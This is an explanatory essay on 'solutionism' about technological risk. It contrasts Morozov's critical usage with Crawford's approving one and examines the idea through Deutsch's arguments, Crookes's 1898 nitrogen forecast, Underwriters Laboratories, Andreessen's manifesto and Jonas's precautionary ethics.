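# Solutionism about technological risk: the view that problems are real but can be solved, and its critics

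## What the word solutionism means

Solutionism means acknowledging that the dangers of technology are real and working to solve them. Jason Crawford, an American writer on the history and philosophy of progress, gave this meaning in 2021 to what had been a pejorative term. In 2013 the writer Evgeny Morozov had used it to attack the habit of treating complex social matters as problems with neat technical answers, and scholars and policy institutes still use it that way.

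These are different claims, and a person could accept both. Crawford recommends a way to deal with a danger once someone has noticed it. Morozov describes a mistake people make earlier, when they decide that something is a problem and what sort of problem it is. A city engineer who is alarmed by deaths on a road and sets out to prevent them is already a solutionist in Crawford's sense. She is also one in Morozov's sense if she goes straight to the camera system she had in mind from the start, without finding out why people are dying there.

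From here on, "solutionism" alone has Crawford's meaning, and "Morozov's sense" refers to the hostile one. A related term, "techno-solutionism", means the belief that every problem has a technological solution. Crawford rejects this belief. Morozov's sense overlaps with techno-solutionism but is broader.

### The word before 2013

In *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013; excerpted in Policy Options), Morozov says that he borrowed the word from architecture and urban planning, where it meant an unhealthy taste for monumental, crowd-pleasing solutions to complex and contentious problems. He quotes Michael Dobbins, whom he calls a design theorist, as complaining that solutionism reaches "for the answer before the questions have been fully asked." Dobbins was also a working planner. According to Steuteville's (2009) review of his book *Urban Design and People*, he had worked in the field for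 more than forty years and headed Atlanta's city planning from 1996 to 2002.

The word is older than its use in planning. *Solutionism*, an entry on the English vocabulary website World Wide Words, dates "solutionist" to 1885 (it later came to mean someone who solves crosswords) and traces the earliest "solutionism" to Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* of 1957. Two years later Edward Hodnett, in a book on working with people, warned against it as a "flabby optimism" that force of personality, brainstorming or talking things over will produce a simple answer. During the Troubles in Northern Ireland, people used the word against those who urged facile settlements. D. M. Fox came closest to the modern use in 1963, when he used "technocratic solutionism" to describe experts' insistence that a problem has a technical solution even when it comes from a conflict of ideas, values or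 interests.

Little in this list concerns technology. Hodnett's solutionist calls a meeting, and only Fox's has technical expertise to sell. The common criticism is that solutionists are hasty or shallow, and people can be hasty with a treaty or a school curriculum as easily as with a gadget. Crawford's main reply to the word's bad reputation is that solutions can be social as well as technical. This is a good reply to the charge of techno-solutionism, but it doesn't answer Hodnett's criticism.

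Crawford was not the first to use the word with approval. World Wide Words also records that the Dow Chemical Company had registered it as a trademark in the United States and advertised under the slogan "Solutionism: the new optimism". Crawford later wanted to distinguish solutionism from optimism.

### Morozov's definition

For Morozov, solutionism is the ideology that justifies a wish to improve everything, from politics to publishing to cooking. People influenced by it recast complex social situations either as neatly defined problems with definite, computable solutions or as transparent processes that anyone could optimise "if only the right algorithms are in place". He was writing about Silicon Valley, at a time when smartphones and cheap sensors had made it possible to intervene in acts as small as making tea or throwing out the rubbish.

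Morozov insisted that his criticism went beyond technological fixes, the physicist Alvin Weinberg's phrase from the 1960s for resolving a social problem with technology and little or no change in behaviour. A poor technological fix may still address a real problem, whereas a solutionist may be trying to solve something that isn't a problem at all. He argued that much of what solutionists want to remove is inefficiency, ambiguity and opacity, which are often "virtues in disguise". He still thought that matters such as climate change, obesity and declining trust in politics were important and urgent, but he preferred to speak of responses to them rather than solutions, and thought that each could be described in more than one way.

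He also named some predecessors who had never used the word: Ivan Illich on professional schooling and medicine, Jane Jacobs on urban planners, Michael Oakeshott on rationalists, and James Scott on states that force their subjects into legible forms. He acknowledged that some would add Friedrich Hayek. These writers agreed on very little politically, so the criticism doesn't belong to either the left or the right.

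Other people's summaries have tended to keep only part of this. World Wide Words glossed Morozov's term as the mistaken belief that technology can benignly and efficiently solve all our problems, which leaves out the false problems. *Technological Fixes*, the Wilson Quarterly's notice of the book, describes a solutionist as someone who invents a problem, passes it off as urgent and then prescribes technology for it. That would make every solutionist problem a fiction, but Morozov had said that many of them are real.

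The simpler definition has prevailed. In *Do All Problems Have Technical Fixes?*, a column in a computing magazine, Hill (2024) credits Moss and Metcalf with identifying "tech solutionism" and defines it as the notion that all problems have tractable technical fixes. A study by the French institute Ifri (2025) describes technological solutionism as a vision that claims to provide technological solutions to inherently complex and many-sided challenges. Ifri adds the political charge that this vision is gaining ground at the expense of the common good, beginning with the environment and civil liberties, and that its strength lies in passing for the only viable path.

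Hill's form of techno-solutionism is easy to refute, since a single problem without a technical fix is enough, and hardly anyone defends it in those words. Half of Morozov's definition, about who decides what counts as a problem, has been dropped. It raises an objection that is much harder to answer and that also applies to Crawford's version of solutionism.

### Crawford's definition

*Three Cheers for Solutionism?* (2020) offered a partial defence of the word some months before Crawford's, and its claim was more modest. It conceded that technology is frustrating and usually falls short of people's ambitions for it, but held that technology can change a problem's boundary conditions, meaning the limits within which everyone else has to work. Its example was the arrival of two or three promising Covid-19 vaccines in under a year, though these did not undo America's political and institutional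 failures in the pandemic.

On his website, Crawford describes himself as a former engineering manager and start-up founder who went on to found the Roots of Progress Institute, a nonprofit that aims to build "a culture of progress". In July 2021 *MIT Technology Review* published his essay *Why I'm a proud solutionist*, whose title uses an insult as a term of pride. Crawford objected to the way debates about technology sort people into optimists and pessimists. He wrote that either outlook can be rational on a specific question, but that both words are too imprecise to serve as a general identity. In his view, people who call themselves optimists can be too quick to play down problems, and those who call themselves pessimists can be too slow to believe in solutions.

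In his blog post about the essay, *My piece for MIT Tech Review on “solutionism” vs. complacency or defeatism*, Crawford names the two failings complacency and defeatism. Complacency is blind optimism, which denies that a problem exists or plays it down, while defeatism is blind pessimism, which denies that a solution is possible. Crawford advised people to be "fundamentally neither optimists nor pessimists, but solutionists."

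Crawford gave a fuller definition in *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, the fifth chapter of *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, a book he published in instalments. He defines solutionism as fully accepting that the costs and risks of progress are real and "enthusiastically stepping up to meet the challenge". For him, this means investigating at the first hint of a problem, before it becomes too glaring to ignore, then measuring, diagnosing and monitoring it, and then preventing, mitigating or curing it.

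The chapter's definition is more demanding than the 2021 essay's, which mostly placed solutionism between two moods. It specifies tasks and when they should begin, so someone can fail to meet it. A manufacturer that waits for injuries before testing a product is not a solutionist by this definition, however energetically it repairs the product afterwards.

The chapter's most important statement for the word's reputation is "Solutionism is not techno-solutionism." Crawford says it is wrong to believe that all problems have a technological solution. He writes that some solutions come from law, education or culture, often in combination with technology. He gives the example of road safety. Seat belts, air bags, anti-lock brakes, traffic lights and divided highways made roads safer, but so did driver's education, driver licensing and moral campaigns against drunk driving.

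He may not fully keep to this broad definition. He devotes nearly all of the rest of the chapter to technical work, because he says popular accounts of progress give it too little credit, and he closes with an appeal to researchers. In his view, activists and governments can help once a problem has arisen, but preventing problems depends on the people at the frontier of science and technology. His own examples are more mixed. American carmakers began their intensive research on exhaust because clean-air laws required drastic cuts in emissions, and a 1938 law first required drug companies to test their products for safety before selling them. The drug law was preventive, at least for every drug that came after it. His examples therefore support his broad definition somewhat better than the division of labour he draws from them.

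Some readers disliked the word even when they liked the chapter. One commenter on The Roots of Progress, Crawford's newsletter, pointed out that "solution" usually suggests something you do once that ends the problem, as in "software solutions" or the "meal solutions" of a grocery aisle. The reply was that there is always a new problem to solve next, sometimes one that the previous solution created. Crawford takes the same view in the chapter. He follows the physicist David Deutsch in saying that all triumphs are temporary, and he asks whether each new problem is a better one to have than the last. The complaint is therefore fair to the word but doesn't apply to the doctrine. Readers could still misunderstand a solutionist who says that a danger "can be solved", since this may only mean that people can exchange it for a smaller one.

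Crawford has since finished the series. He wrote in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto, wrapup and publishing announcement* (The Roots of Progress) that MIT Press would publish a revised version, which he expected in early 2027. A bookseller lists what appears to be the same book for May 2027 under a new title, *The Progress Manifesto* (Crawford, 2027).

### Who disagrees with whom

Crawford writes on behalf of a movement. The Roots of Progress Institute's *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* announces the book as a framework that "the progress movement" can use to understand what it is doing, and as a moral defence of material progress. It holds that science, technology and industry are good because they promote human well-being, and not in themselves. The bookseller's promotional description of Crawford's coming book says the movement is already influential in Silicon Valley, among prominent academics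 and increasingly in both American political parties, which shows the readers the book is meant for.

Critics of technology in the social sciences take the other side. Benjamin and Byrum, writing in connection with the Just Tech programme of the Social Science Research Council in the United States, urge people to resist the assumption that solutions to problems created by technology "are to be found in technology". They want investment in people, ideas and frameworks that could transform the systems in which technology sits, and they point out that the communities police have watched most closely are more likely than others to suffer from new devices. Strictly, none of this contradicts Crawford, who also says that solutions can come from law and culture. The two sides disagree about where money and attention should go and who gets to describe the problem.

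Researchers on catastrophic risk are harder to classify. They study dangers such as engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence, including existential risks, which are those of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. They are not complacent, and those who work on safeguards are not defeatists either. The description of *The Progress Manifesto* nevertheless groups "doomers" with the skeptics who accuse technology of ruining the planet and stealing jobs. Crawford himself is more careful. He acknowledges that some people think society is running dangerous risks from AI and biotechnology while others think safety concerns have gone too far, and he says both could be right if people are worrying too much about minor risks and ignoring major ones.

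Another commenter on The Roots of Progress found the chapter's larger conclusions almost too unproblematic to be interesting, and wished that Crawford had spent more time on trade-offs and edge cases. The commenter has a point, since few people will say they are against noticing problems and trying to solve them. The definition becomes controversial only where it assumes that people can tell what the problem is, that some available means will work on it, and that there will be enough time.

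Each of those assumptions has drawn an objection. Morozov objects that solutionists define problems wrongly, so by the time they have solved one, it has become something else or turns out never to have been a problem. A second objection is that even when a problem is real, engineering may be the wrong tool, because it works on some kinds of problem but fails on those where people disagree about what a good outcome would be. Crawford's wider toolkit of law, education and culture answers this only if those tools work where engineering does not. The last objection is that solutions may come too late. Crawford admits that in the past people "were burned by fires, poisoned by drugs, and choked by smog" before anyone solved those problems. Enough people survived to learn from those harms, but some risks may leave no survivors to try again.

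## The solutionist case: problems are real and can be solved

Crawford's definition of solutionism combines four claims about any given danger:

1. The problem is real.
2. It is soluble in principle: people could solve it if they knew enough.
3. It is soluble in time: they can solve it before the harm becomes unacceptable or irreversible.
4. They ought to try.

People establish that a problem is real by measuring it, as fire insurers do when they add up their losses. David Deutsch argued from physics in 2011 that problems are soluble in principle. It is harder to show that a particular problem can be solved in time, because that depends on how fast the harm is growing and how close anyone is to a remedy. The general record of human ingenuity is only weak evidence that it will be. The claim that people have a duty to try needs the least support, because if a harm is large and the research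 is cheap, even a one-in-ten chance of success is a good reason to begin.

The claim that problems can be solved in time matters most, because solutionists want to keep a technology while they deal with its harms. Suppose a factory's waste is damaging a river, and chemists are confident that someone will eventually learn to neutralise it. If that will take two years, there is a case for keeping the factory open. If it will take a century, the same confidence is a reason to fund the chemists and close the factory. Someone can therefore accept the other three claims and still reject what solutionists usually recommend.

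### Deutsch's argument from physics

Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* contains the most ambitious defence of solubility in principle, and Crawford relies on it. Deutsch argues that for any physical change people might want, such as curing a disease or cooling the planet by a degree, either the laws of nature forbid it or people can achieve it with the right knowledge. If the laws allowed a change that no amount of knowledge could bring about, something would have to explain why every attempt failed whatever people knew. That regularity would itself be a law of nature, so the laws would forbid the change after all.

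Deutsch's principle of optimism holds that all evils come from insufficient knowledge. If a harm persists and no law of nature requires it, people don't yet know how to remove it. He thinks problems are inevitable, because people's knowledge always contains errors and each solution puts them in a new situation with new problems, but he holds that these problems are soluble too.

The argument is hard to fault, but it proves less than it seems to, because it doesn't establish how quickly people will acquire the knowledge they need. Deutsch remarks that before our ancestors learned to make fire, some must have died of cold with the materials that would have saved them right beneath them, even though their problem was soluble. He also holds that nobody can predict the content of future knowledge, so anyone who accepts his view can't consistently promise that a particular discovery will arrive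 by a particular date.

The principle that all evils come from a lack of knowledge also depends on a broad definition of "knowledge". Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin's effect on bacteria, warned early on that they could evolve resistance, and doctors overprescribed the drug anyway. Deutsch could reply that people also lacked knowledge of how to build institutions that make doctors heed a warning. That reply saves the principle by extending it to incentives and self-restraint, but the principle then gives no reason to turn to scientific research before legislation.

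### From possible to found

Crawford, in *Problem-solving is fundamental to human nature*, tries to show that if solutions exist, we are likely to find them. He concedes that the hardest problems have no known solutions, which is what makes them the hardest. Anyone who expects progress to continue therefore has to believe in solutions that nobody can yet describe. He admits that this feels like wishful thinking, but offers two facts to show that it isn't.

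One reason to think problems can be solved is the number of possibilities still unexplored. Chemists have estimated that more than 10⁶⁰ small molecules are possible, while the largest databases list about 10⁸. For proteins 300 amino acids long, there are about 10³⁹⁰ possible sequences. Even if only one in 10¹¹ of them has a function, that leaves 10³⁷⁹. Crawford extends the point to laws and moral philosophies, which also combine simpler elements and which people have explored even less.

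There are too many possibilities to try one at a time. Crawford calculates that if every star in the observable universe had a planet full of biochemists, each testing a molecule every nanosecond, they would need over a hundred billion years to get through the small molecules. But he adds that the possibilities have a structure people can exploit. Working solutions often resemble other working solutions, so a chemist who slightly alters a useful molecule has some hope of finding another. People can also understand why something works and skip most of the search. His example is ML01, a genetically engineered wine yeast. Winemakers had long used a bacterium to turn sour malic acid into milder lactic acid, but it was slow and unreliable. Engineers gave the yeast the bacterium's gene for the enzyme that converts the acid, along with a transport gene from another yeast, so winemakers no longer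 needed the bacterium.

This is a good explanation of how people have managed to invent anything, but a much weaker reason to expect a solution to a given problem. The huge numbers are counts of candidates, and the chance of finding a solution depends on how many of those candidates solve the problem and how far they are from anything people already understand. For example, a protein with some function is rarely the one a particular patient needs. ML01's makers also had a great advantage because they already knew of an organism that did the job, whereas researchers who face a disease of unknown cause have nothing to copy.

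Crawford also argues from the track record. He writes that over the long run "blind" optimism would have predicted events better than "sober" pessimism, since people did find the next oil field and the next antibiotic. But a long-run record hides how long solutions took. Physicians treated syphilis with mercury, which Crawford himself says nearly killed the patient, for some four centuries before penicillin replaced it. A list of solved problems would count syphilis as a success, even though patients died before penicillin was available.

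Crawford also recommends restating any argument against progress as a claim that some problem can't be solved. This is useful because it makes a pessimist name the problem, but it can also change the argument's meaning. He reads moral objections to social media as claims that we can't solve addiction to it. Many parents who object would say that the companies could make their products less addictive but won't, because addiction is profitable.

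All of this comes from the version of the book that Crawford published in instalments. The MIT Press edition is not due until May 2027, so readers can't yet tell what he has changed.

### The wheat speech of 1898

Crawford's model solutionist, in his 2021 essay, is the English chemist Sir William Crookes. In his *Address of the President before the British Association*, delivered in Bristol in September 1898, Crookes warned that England and "all civilized nations" were in deadly peril of not having enough to eat, then said that chemists could prevent it. The speech illustrates the four claims in a single case and includes enough arithmetic for a reader to check them.

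Crookes counted 516.5 million "bread-eaters", people who lived on wheat, and their number was growing by more than six million a year. Farmers had about 163 million acres under wheat, which produced 2,070 million bushels at the average yield of 12.7 bushels an acre. He estimated how much land each wheat-growing country could add, and the total came to some 100 million acres. At the same yield, the new land would produce 1,270 million bushels, just enough to feed the growing population until 1931, after which there would be no more land to add.

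The alternative was to grow more on each acre. Crookes expected demand to reach 3,260 million bushels in thirty years, which the existing fields could supply if they yielded 20 bushels an acre. Wheat needs nitrogen in a "fixed" form, combined with other elements, and Crookes had good evidence that supplying it raised yields. At Rothamsted, an experimental farm in England, Sir John Lawes and Sir Henry Gilbert had grown wheat on one field for thirteen years without manure and harvested an average of 11.9 bushels an acre. Over the next thirteen years they applied five hundredweight of nitrate of soda per acre each year, along with other minerals, and the average rose to 36.4 bushels, a gain of one bushel for about every 23 pounds of nitrate. At that rate, adding the 7.3 bushels an acre needed to reach 20 across the world's wheat fields would take about 12 million tons of nitrate a year.

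Chile, the only large source, exported about 1.2 million tons of nitrate. Crookes reported that cautious local authorities expected the good deposits to last twenty to thirty years at the current rate. There might be enough for fifty years if manufacturers learned to use the poorer material as well. At the rate the world's wheat required, it would all be gone in four years. He also considered sources such as guano, ammonia from gasworks, clover crops and town sewage, and judged each too small, too uncertain or not yet practical.

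The atmosphere, however, holds about seven tons of nitrogen above every square yard of ground, though plants like wheat can't use it in this free state. Crookes had shown in 1892 that a strong electric current makes air burn and form nitrous and nitric acids, and the physicist Lord Rayleigh had repeated the experiment on a larger scale while trying to isolate argon. From Rayleigh's results, Crookes calculated that a ton of nitrate would take 14,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. With cheap water power from Niagara, he thought a ton would cost no more than £5, compared with £7 10s for Chilean nitrate.

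Crookes had measurements of the problem and a laboratory demonstration that a solution was physically possible, but he did not yet have a working process. He told his audience that nobody had fixed more than a small amount of nitrogen, and then only at a cost far above the market price. When he said that artificial nitrate was "clearly within view", he was judging from one small experiment and an estimate of costs that the problem could be solved in time.

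He badly miscalculated when he claimed that Niagara alone could power the production of all 12 million tons without much lessening its flow. On his own figures, this would take 168 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or about 19 gigawatts of continuous power. The power stations on both sides of Niagara today have a total capacity of roughly 5 gigawatts, so the falls could not have powered production on that scale unless engineers had made his method several times more efficient.

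### How the nitrogen problem was solved

Chemists solved the problem, but by a different method from the one Crookes had suggested. In 1909 Fritz Haber demonstrated in Germany that nitrogen and hydrogen combine into ammonia under high pressure with a catalyst. Carl Bosch and his colleagues at the chemical company BASF turned this into an industrial process and opened their first full-scale plant in 1913, fifteen years after the speech. Producers in Norway, which has plenty of water power, did use Crookes's method of fixing nitrogen with electricity. In his introduction to the third edition of Crookes's *The Wheat Problem* (1917), Lord Rhondda, Britain's wartime Food Controller, explained that the German method did not depend on cheap electricity, so countries without waterfalls could use it too.

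This supports Crawford's reading of the speech. Crookes had identified the right bottleneck, and chemists removed it well before 1931, the date he had given. He had also chosen a problem with more than one possible solution, so his mistake about the method did little harm.

Crookes's date for the shortage was wrong, though, for reasons that had little to do with chemistry. Giffen's review of *The Wheat Problem* in *Nature* sets out the forecast's two premises, that the number of wheat-eaters would keep growing and that the land available for wheat was limited. The number of wheat-eaters did keep growing, but farmers found far more land than Crookes thought possible. He had said that the United States had no prairie left for wheat and would be importing it within a generation, but it is still one of the largest exporters. The world now has some 540 million acres under wheat, according to recent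 Food and Agriculture Organization figures, compared with Crookes's limit of about 263 million. Countries that his total left out account for some of the difference, but far from all of it. In the early 1930s, when the shortage was due to begin, farmers were in distress because they had grown more wheat than they could sell.

Fertiliser had not produced that surplus either. In his preface of 1917, Crookes complained of the "very poor increase of yield" over the previous twenty years, and synthetic nitrogen came into general use on grain only after the Second World War. The world got past 1931 mainly by ploughing more land. The famine was not due when Crookes said it was, and Haber's ammonia became indispensable later, when the population was much larger. Short accounts that go straight from the warning to the invention make it look as if the invention arrived just in time to prevent the famine.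 Vaclav Smil estimated in *Enriching the Earth* (2001) that about two in five people then alive depended on synthetic nitrogen for their food. Average wheat yields are now around 50 bushels an acre.

His 1931 deadline also assumed that yields would stay the same. If farmers had both ploughed the extra 100 million acres and reached 20 bushels an acre, they would have had about 5,260 million bushels on his own figures, far more than he thought would be needed. Chile's nitrates did not run short when he had predicted either. Nineteen years after the speech, Rhondda wrote that they were "in abundance" there and that the trouble was a lack of ships to carry them.

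People at the time noticed how confident the forecast was. Three days after the speech, The Spectator compared it with the "sensational predictions" of a coal famine that the economist Stanley Jevons had made in 1865. Crookes had mentioned Jevons himself, saying that running out of fixed nitrogen would be far worse. In the preface to the first edition, he called his remarks a warning and not a prophecy, and invited his critics to stone him as a false prophet if the next generation proved him wrong. The distinction is partly fair, because a warning can lead people to prevent what it predicts. But Crookes's forecast failed partly for reasons unrelated to his warning, including the expansion of wheat growing in Canada and Argentina.

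Crawford's account also leaves out whom Crookes was trying to save. Crookes called wheat the food of "the great Caucasian race", and said that unless chemists learned to fix nitrogen, this race would lose its place in the world to peoples who ate other grains. He almost ruled out the possibility that Europeans might eat maize or rye bread. He also reported that Russian peasants were starving while growers exported wheat, but as a sign that Russian exports could not last. The nitrogen figures don't depend on his racial views, but those views shaped what he counted as the problem.

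### What the solution cost

Crookes knew that fixed nitrogen had military uses, and warned that a shortage would mean "even the extinction of gunpowder". During the First World War the British navy cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate, and Rhondda recorded that the Germans were fixing nitrogen "for food and for explosives". Without the new process Germany would probably have run out of munitions years before it surrendered. The same factories supplied nitrogen for both purposes, so any country that could make the fertiliser also had the means to make shells.

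The environmental damage has grown with the benefit. Lassaletta and colleagues, in *50 Year Trends in Nitrogen Use Efficiency of World Cropping Systems* (2014), estimated that only 47 per cent of the nitrogen added to the world's cropland ends up in the harvest. Much of the rest washes into rivers and coastal waters, where it feeds algae that use up the oxygen, or escapes into the air, partly as nitrous oxide, a powerful greenhouse gas. Making ammonia also accounts for about 2 per cent of the world's final energy consumption and 1.3 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions from the energy system, according to the International Energy Agency's *Ammonia Technology Roadmap* (2021).

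Deutsch and Crawford would not regard this as a refutation, because they expect solutions to create new problems. Polluted rivers are surely the better problem to have, since very few people would give up the food that feeds two people in five to have clean ones. But the pollution sometimes harms people other than those who eat the food, such as the residents of a fishing village beside a dead stretch of coast.

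Crookes did ask whether his solution would merely shift the difficulty "a little further back", but he only checked whether there would be enough electricity. Satisfied that there would be, he declared, "The future can take care of itself." By 1917 he was warning his readers about the danger of "trusting to the future to look after itself". He was thinking of British farming rather than pollution, but this later attitude is closer to the one Crawford recommends.

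### Safety as part of progress

If every solution brings new dangers, a solutionist needs a view about how much care to take. In the chapter where he defines solutionism, Crawford argues that health and safety are part of progress, so there is no trade-off between safety and progress. People want drugs to make them healthy, and getting poisonous drugs faster would not do that. He later accepts that testing delays new drugs, so there is a trade-off between speed and safety. The two claims are compatible if speed and safety are both part of progress, because the trade-off is then between two things people want from a drug.

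Crawford had worked on this idea earlier in an essay on the philosophy of safety. After readers responded to his *Draft for comment*, he began to call safety a "dimension" of progress instead of a "part", and added a discussion of trade-offs. "Dimension" is the better word because safety can be traded against other qualities. A car has a speed, a price and a level of safety, and its designers can improve one at the expense of another. In the draft, Crawford had argued that there was no reason to stop improving safety as long as any risk remained. A commenter replied that safety has diminishing returns like everything else, and that people who think every little helps end up with senseless rules and very high costs. The objection is sound, and people who count safety as a dimension of progress still have to decide how much of it to aim for.

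Crawford's opponents can also use this definition to defend a pause, because if safety counts as progress, so does a delay that improves safety enough. Crawford partly accepts this. He would allow narrow bans, for example on experiments that make pathogens more dangerous for little scientific benefit, and temporary bans while researchers work out safety procedures, as geneticists did around the Asilomar conference of 1975. He opposes bans on broad areas of research and any general slowdown, partly because general wealth and knowledge protect people from dangers that nobody has foreseen, as a broad antiviral drug would protect them from a new virus.

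The draft also argues that safety requires institutions, including standards, training, laws and systems for reporting mistakes. American aviation authorities encourage anonymous reports of safety incidents and treat violations more leniently if someone has reported them. Laws that made employers compensate injured workers gave factory owners a financial reason to prevent injuries. Both measures gave people more incentive to be honest or careful, without requiring a new device.

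### Underwriters Laboratories

Crawford's best example is Underwriters Laboratories, or UL, which American fire insurers sponsored from the 1890s. People had expected electric light to reduce fires by replacing candles and oil lamps. Instead, insurers were paying for fires in buildings they had thought safe, and some suspected arson. By the early 1890s they had traced the losses to faulty electrical products and installations, with exposed wiring and unsafe heating elements. One insurance executive remembered that petroleum had caused some of the greatest fires when it was new in the 1850s, until people learned its properties and wrote rules for using it. He saw no reason they couldn't do the same for electricity.

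The engineers at UL turned such rules into tests. They checked the thickness of each layer of a wire, from the metal core to the outer cotton. They flexed and pulled a sample to judge its elasticity, analysed the rubber chemically, and ran current through the wire under water to look for leaks. They also tested for misuse, assuming that careless people would buy the product and that boys would drop small objects into it. When a manufacturer planned to sell a toaster for ten cents, the engineers set it on a bare pine board with a square of asbestos in place of the bread, and it was in flames within six minutes. They tested building materials in a furnace with a hydraulic ram, which heated a column as a great fire would while pressing on it with the weight of several storeys.

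A manufacturer could send Underwriters Laboratories (UL) a good sample and sell a worse product, so UL's staff also bought goods on the open market and tested them. They inspected hundreds of factories too, giving them grades and demerits. Products that passed could carry the UL label. Buyers came to trust the label enough to pay noticeably more, which gave manufacturers a reason to pay for the tests. By 1923 UL was labelling over half a billion items a year.

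The procedure depends on every one of these steps. Without inspection, a label is only the manufacturer's assurance. Crawford calls the CE mark UL's European counterpart, but for most products the manufacturer applies that mark on its own declaration, without an outside laboratory. The insurers also had a financial reason to prevent fires, whether or not any government told them to, because they paid for the damage. Few other harms fall so directly on an industry that has the funds to investigate them. Fertiliser pollution in rivers, for example, is not insured in this way.

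It is harder to say how many fires UL prevented. Most of Crawford's details come from two early histories by Harry Chase Brearley, who plainly admired the organisation, and the figures he takes from them are counts of tests and labels. Crawford adds that arson now causes more fires in the United States than appliances or electronics do, but electrical codes, better materials and fire inspectors also contributed to that improvement. The case is strong evidence that people can build a working system for finding and removing a hazard, but weaker evidence of how much that system achieved.

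The system was also late. The insurers began investigating because buildings were already burning. Crawford wants people to become proactive, by which he means predicting problems and testing a technology before it goes into wide use. He thinks this is already happening. The first cars had weak brakes and no seat belts, and their drivers took no test. The death rate per vehicle in 1913 was about twenty times today's. The self-driving car company Waymo, by contrast, tested its vehicles extensively, and he cites a study that found 92 per cent fewer injuries and 88 per cent less property damage than with human drivers. But those figures are per mile driven, so the company could get them only by putting the cars on the road. Earlier tests can make the first real trial less risky, but they can't entirely replace it.

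Even when everyone agrees to test in advance, someone has to know how. In 1937 a poisonous preparation of a new drug killed over a hundred people in the United States. Congress required safety tests the next year, but the law couldn't specify how many animals to use, which species, or how long to watch them. Food and Drug Administration scientists spent about two decades working this out. In their 1959 guidelines, they called for at least three species, one of them not a rodent, and warned researchers not to assume that a drug was safe just because it resembled an older one, since small chemical changes could have large effects.

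Dangers that nobody has thought of are the hardest to test for. Crawford points out that at first no one guessed X-rays could be harmful, since people could neither see nor feel them, and he accepts that theory can reveal only so much ahead of experience. A commenter on the draft recommended the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that people become safer by trying things and correcting their errors, and that they could never act if they first had to know how each action would turn out. Crawford replied that he largely agreed, except about catastrophic risks, where an error would do too much harm, and existential ones, where people would have no chance to learn from it.

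## How solutionism differs from optimism and from pessimism

Few serious writers deny that problems exist or that they can be solved. If optimism and pessimism mean those denials, Crawford's advice to be neither optimists nor pessimists is easy to follow. Most serious writers agree with solutionists that some dangers are real and that people should work on them, but they disagree about how likely a solution is to be found in time and what to do until then.

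### Andreessen and the New Optimists

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen states the optimistic view boldly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He holds that there is "no material problem", natural or technological in origin, that more technology can't solve. His examples are starvation, which people solved with the Green Revolution (the high-yielding crops and farming methods of the mid-twentieth century), and darkness, which they solved with electric lighting. He also argues that an economy can grow only through more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can keep growth going because rich societies are losing population and resources are sharply limited. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture about 2 per cent of its economic value, while the rest goes to everyone else.

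His best argument is about the harm done by delay, which is easy to overlook because people who block a technology never meet those it would have saved. He thinks nuclear fission could have supplied nearly unlimited clean energy, and he blames its abandonment on the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that people should guard against a serious danger without waiting for proof of it. He says the principle's inventors meant it to stop nuclear power, but historians usually trace it to West German environmental policy, especially on air pollution. He makes the same argument about artificial intelligence, and calls the deaths it could have prevented without a slowdown "a form of murder". That is an exaggeration, since failing to invent a cure isn't killing anyone. But he is right to count the dangers a technology removes as well as those it adds.

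Solutionists disagree with Andreessen about the work of finding dangers. His manifesto describes a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology, and the names he gives it include "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". The engineers at Underwriters Laboratories were doing risk management when they set fire to a ten-cent toaster, and their testing made electric appliances easier to sell. Andreessen might well approve of a private laboratory that charges for its tests. Still, he proposes to tell worried people that "their fears are unwarranted and the future is bright", whereas a solutionist would first have to test whether the fears are warranted. He also ends by quoting Deutsch's view that the future is open and not predetermined, in which case he can't know that it is bright. Fortune (2023) read the manifesto as a political-economic tract largely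 concerned with attacking Andreessen's ideological opponents, which may explain why he treats safety work as an opposing ideology.

The "New Optimists" are more careful and argue from long-run trends. Crawford lists Steven Pinker, Matt Ridley, Johan Norberg, Max Roser and the late Hans Rosling as writers given this name. Compared with two centuries ago, people live longer, far fewer of their children die, and a much smaller share of them are extremely poor. Critics such as David Runciman and Jason Hickel accuse the New Optimists of overlooking the poverty that remains and the risk of catastrophes such as nuclear war.

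In Big Think's *An end to doomerism*, the environmental researcher Hannah Ritchie argues for optimism as a working attitude. She calls blind optimism dumb and dangerous, and defines the better kind as "seeing problems as challenges that are solvable". For example, a team that has failed with 99 vaccines needs some reason to try a hundredth. She also cites a survey of 26,000 people in 28 countries, who answered eight questions on global development and then predicted whether the world would be better off in fifteen years. Nearly two-thirds of those with at least five right answers said it would, compared with 17 per cent of those with none.

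Ritchie admits that this is only a correlation. It may be weaker than it looks. If the correct answers were mostly the cheerful ones, as in Rosling's quizzes, a cheerful person could score well by guessing. She concludes that people seem to need to recognise past progress before they can believe in further progress. Edward Jenner seems to be a counterexample, since he tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796 with very little medical progress to encourage him.

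Her definition of optimism is nearly Crawford's definition of solutionism. But unlike the New Optimists, solutionists don't rely on a trend of past improvement. Someone who thought the world had been getting worse since 1800 could still acknowledge a danger and work on it. The trend is also a poor guide to new dangers, because it averages over past events.

### Jonas's rule

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984), the philosopher Hans Jonas set out to rethink ethics for an age of nuclear weapons, ecological damage and genetic engineering. He argued that when people disagree about where a powerful technology will lead, the worse forecast should count for more.

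Jonas reasoned that evolution takes small steps and can recover from mistakes, while engineers take large steps quickly and leave little time for correction. Technologies also tend to gather momentum once people use them, so the best time to stop one is at the start. Above all, he thought that nobody may risk the whole of humanity, however attractive the possible gain. *The Imperative of Responsibility* (Berdinesen, 2023), an essay named after Jonas's book, explains that he believed the promise of modern technology had turned into a threat inseparable from the technology.

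Jonas also thought that fear could teach people something. He called this the heuristics of fear, where a heuristic is a practical aid to discovery. As Franzini Tibaldeo (2015) summarises the idea in *Heurystyka strachu*, people recognise what matters to them when they see that they might lose it. A town may not think much about its groundwater until someone proposes a chemical plant beside the wells.

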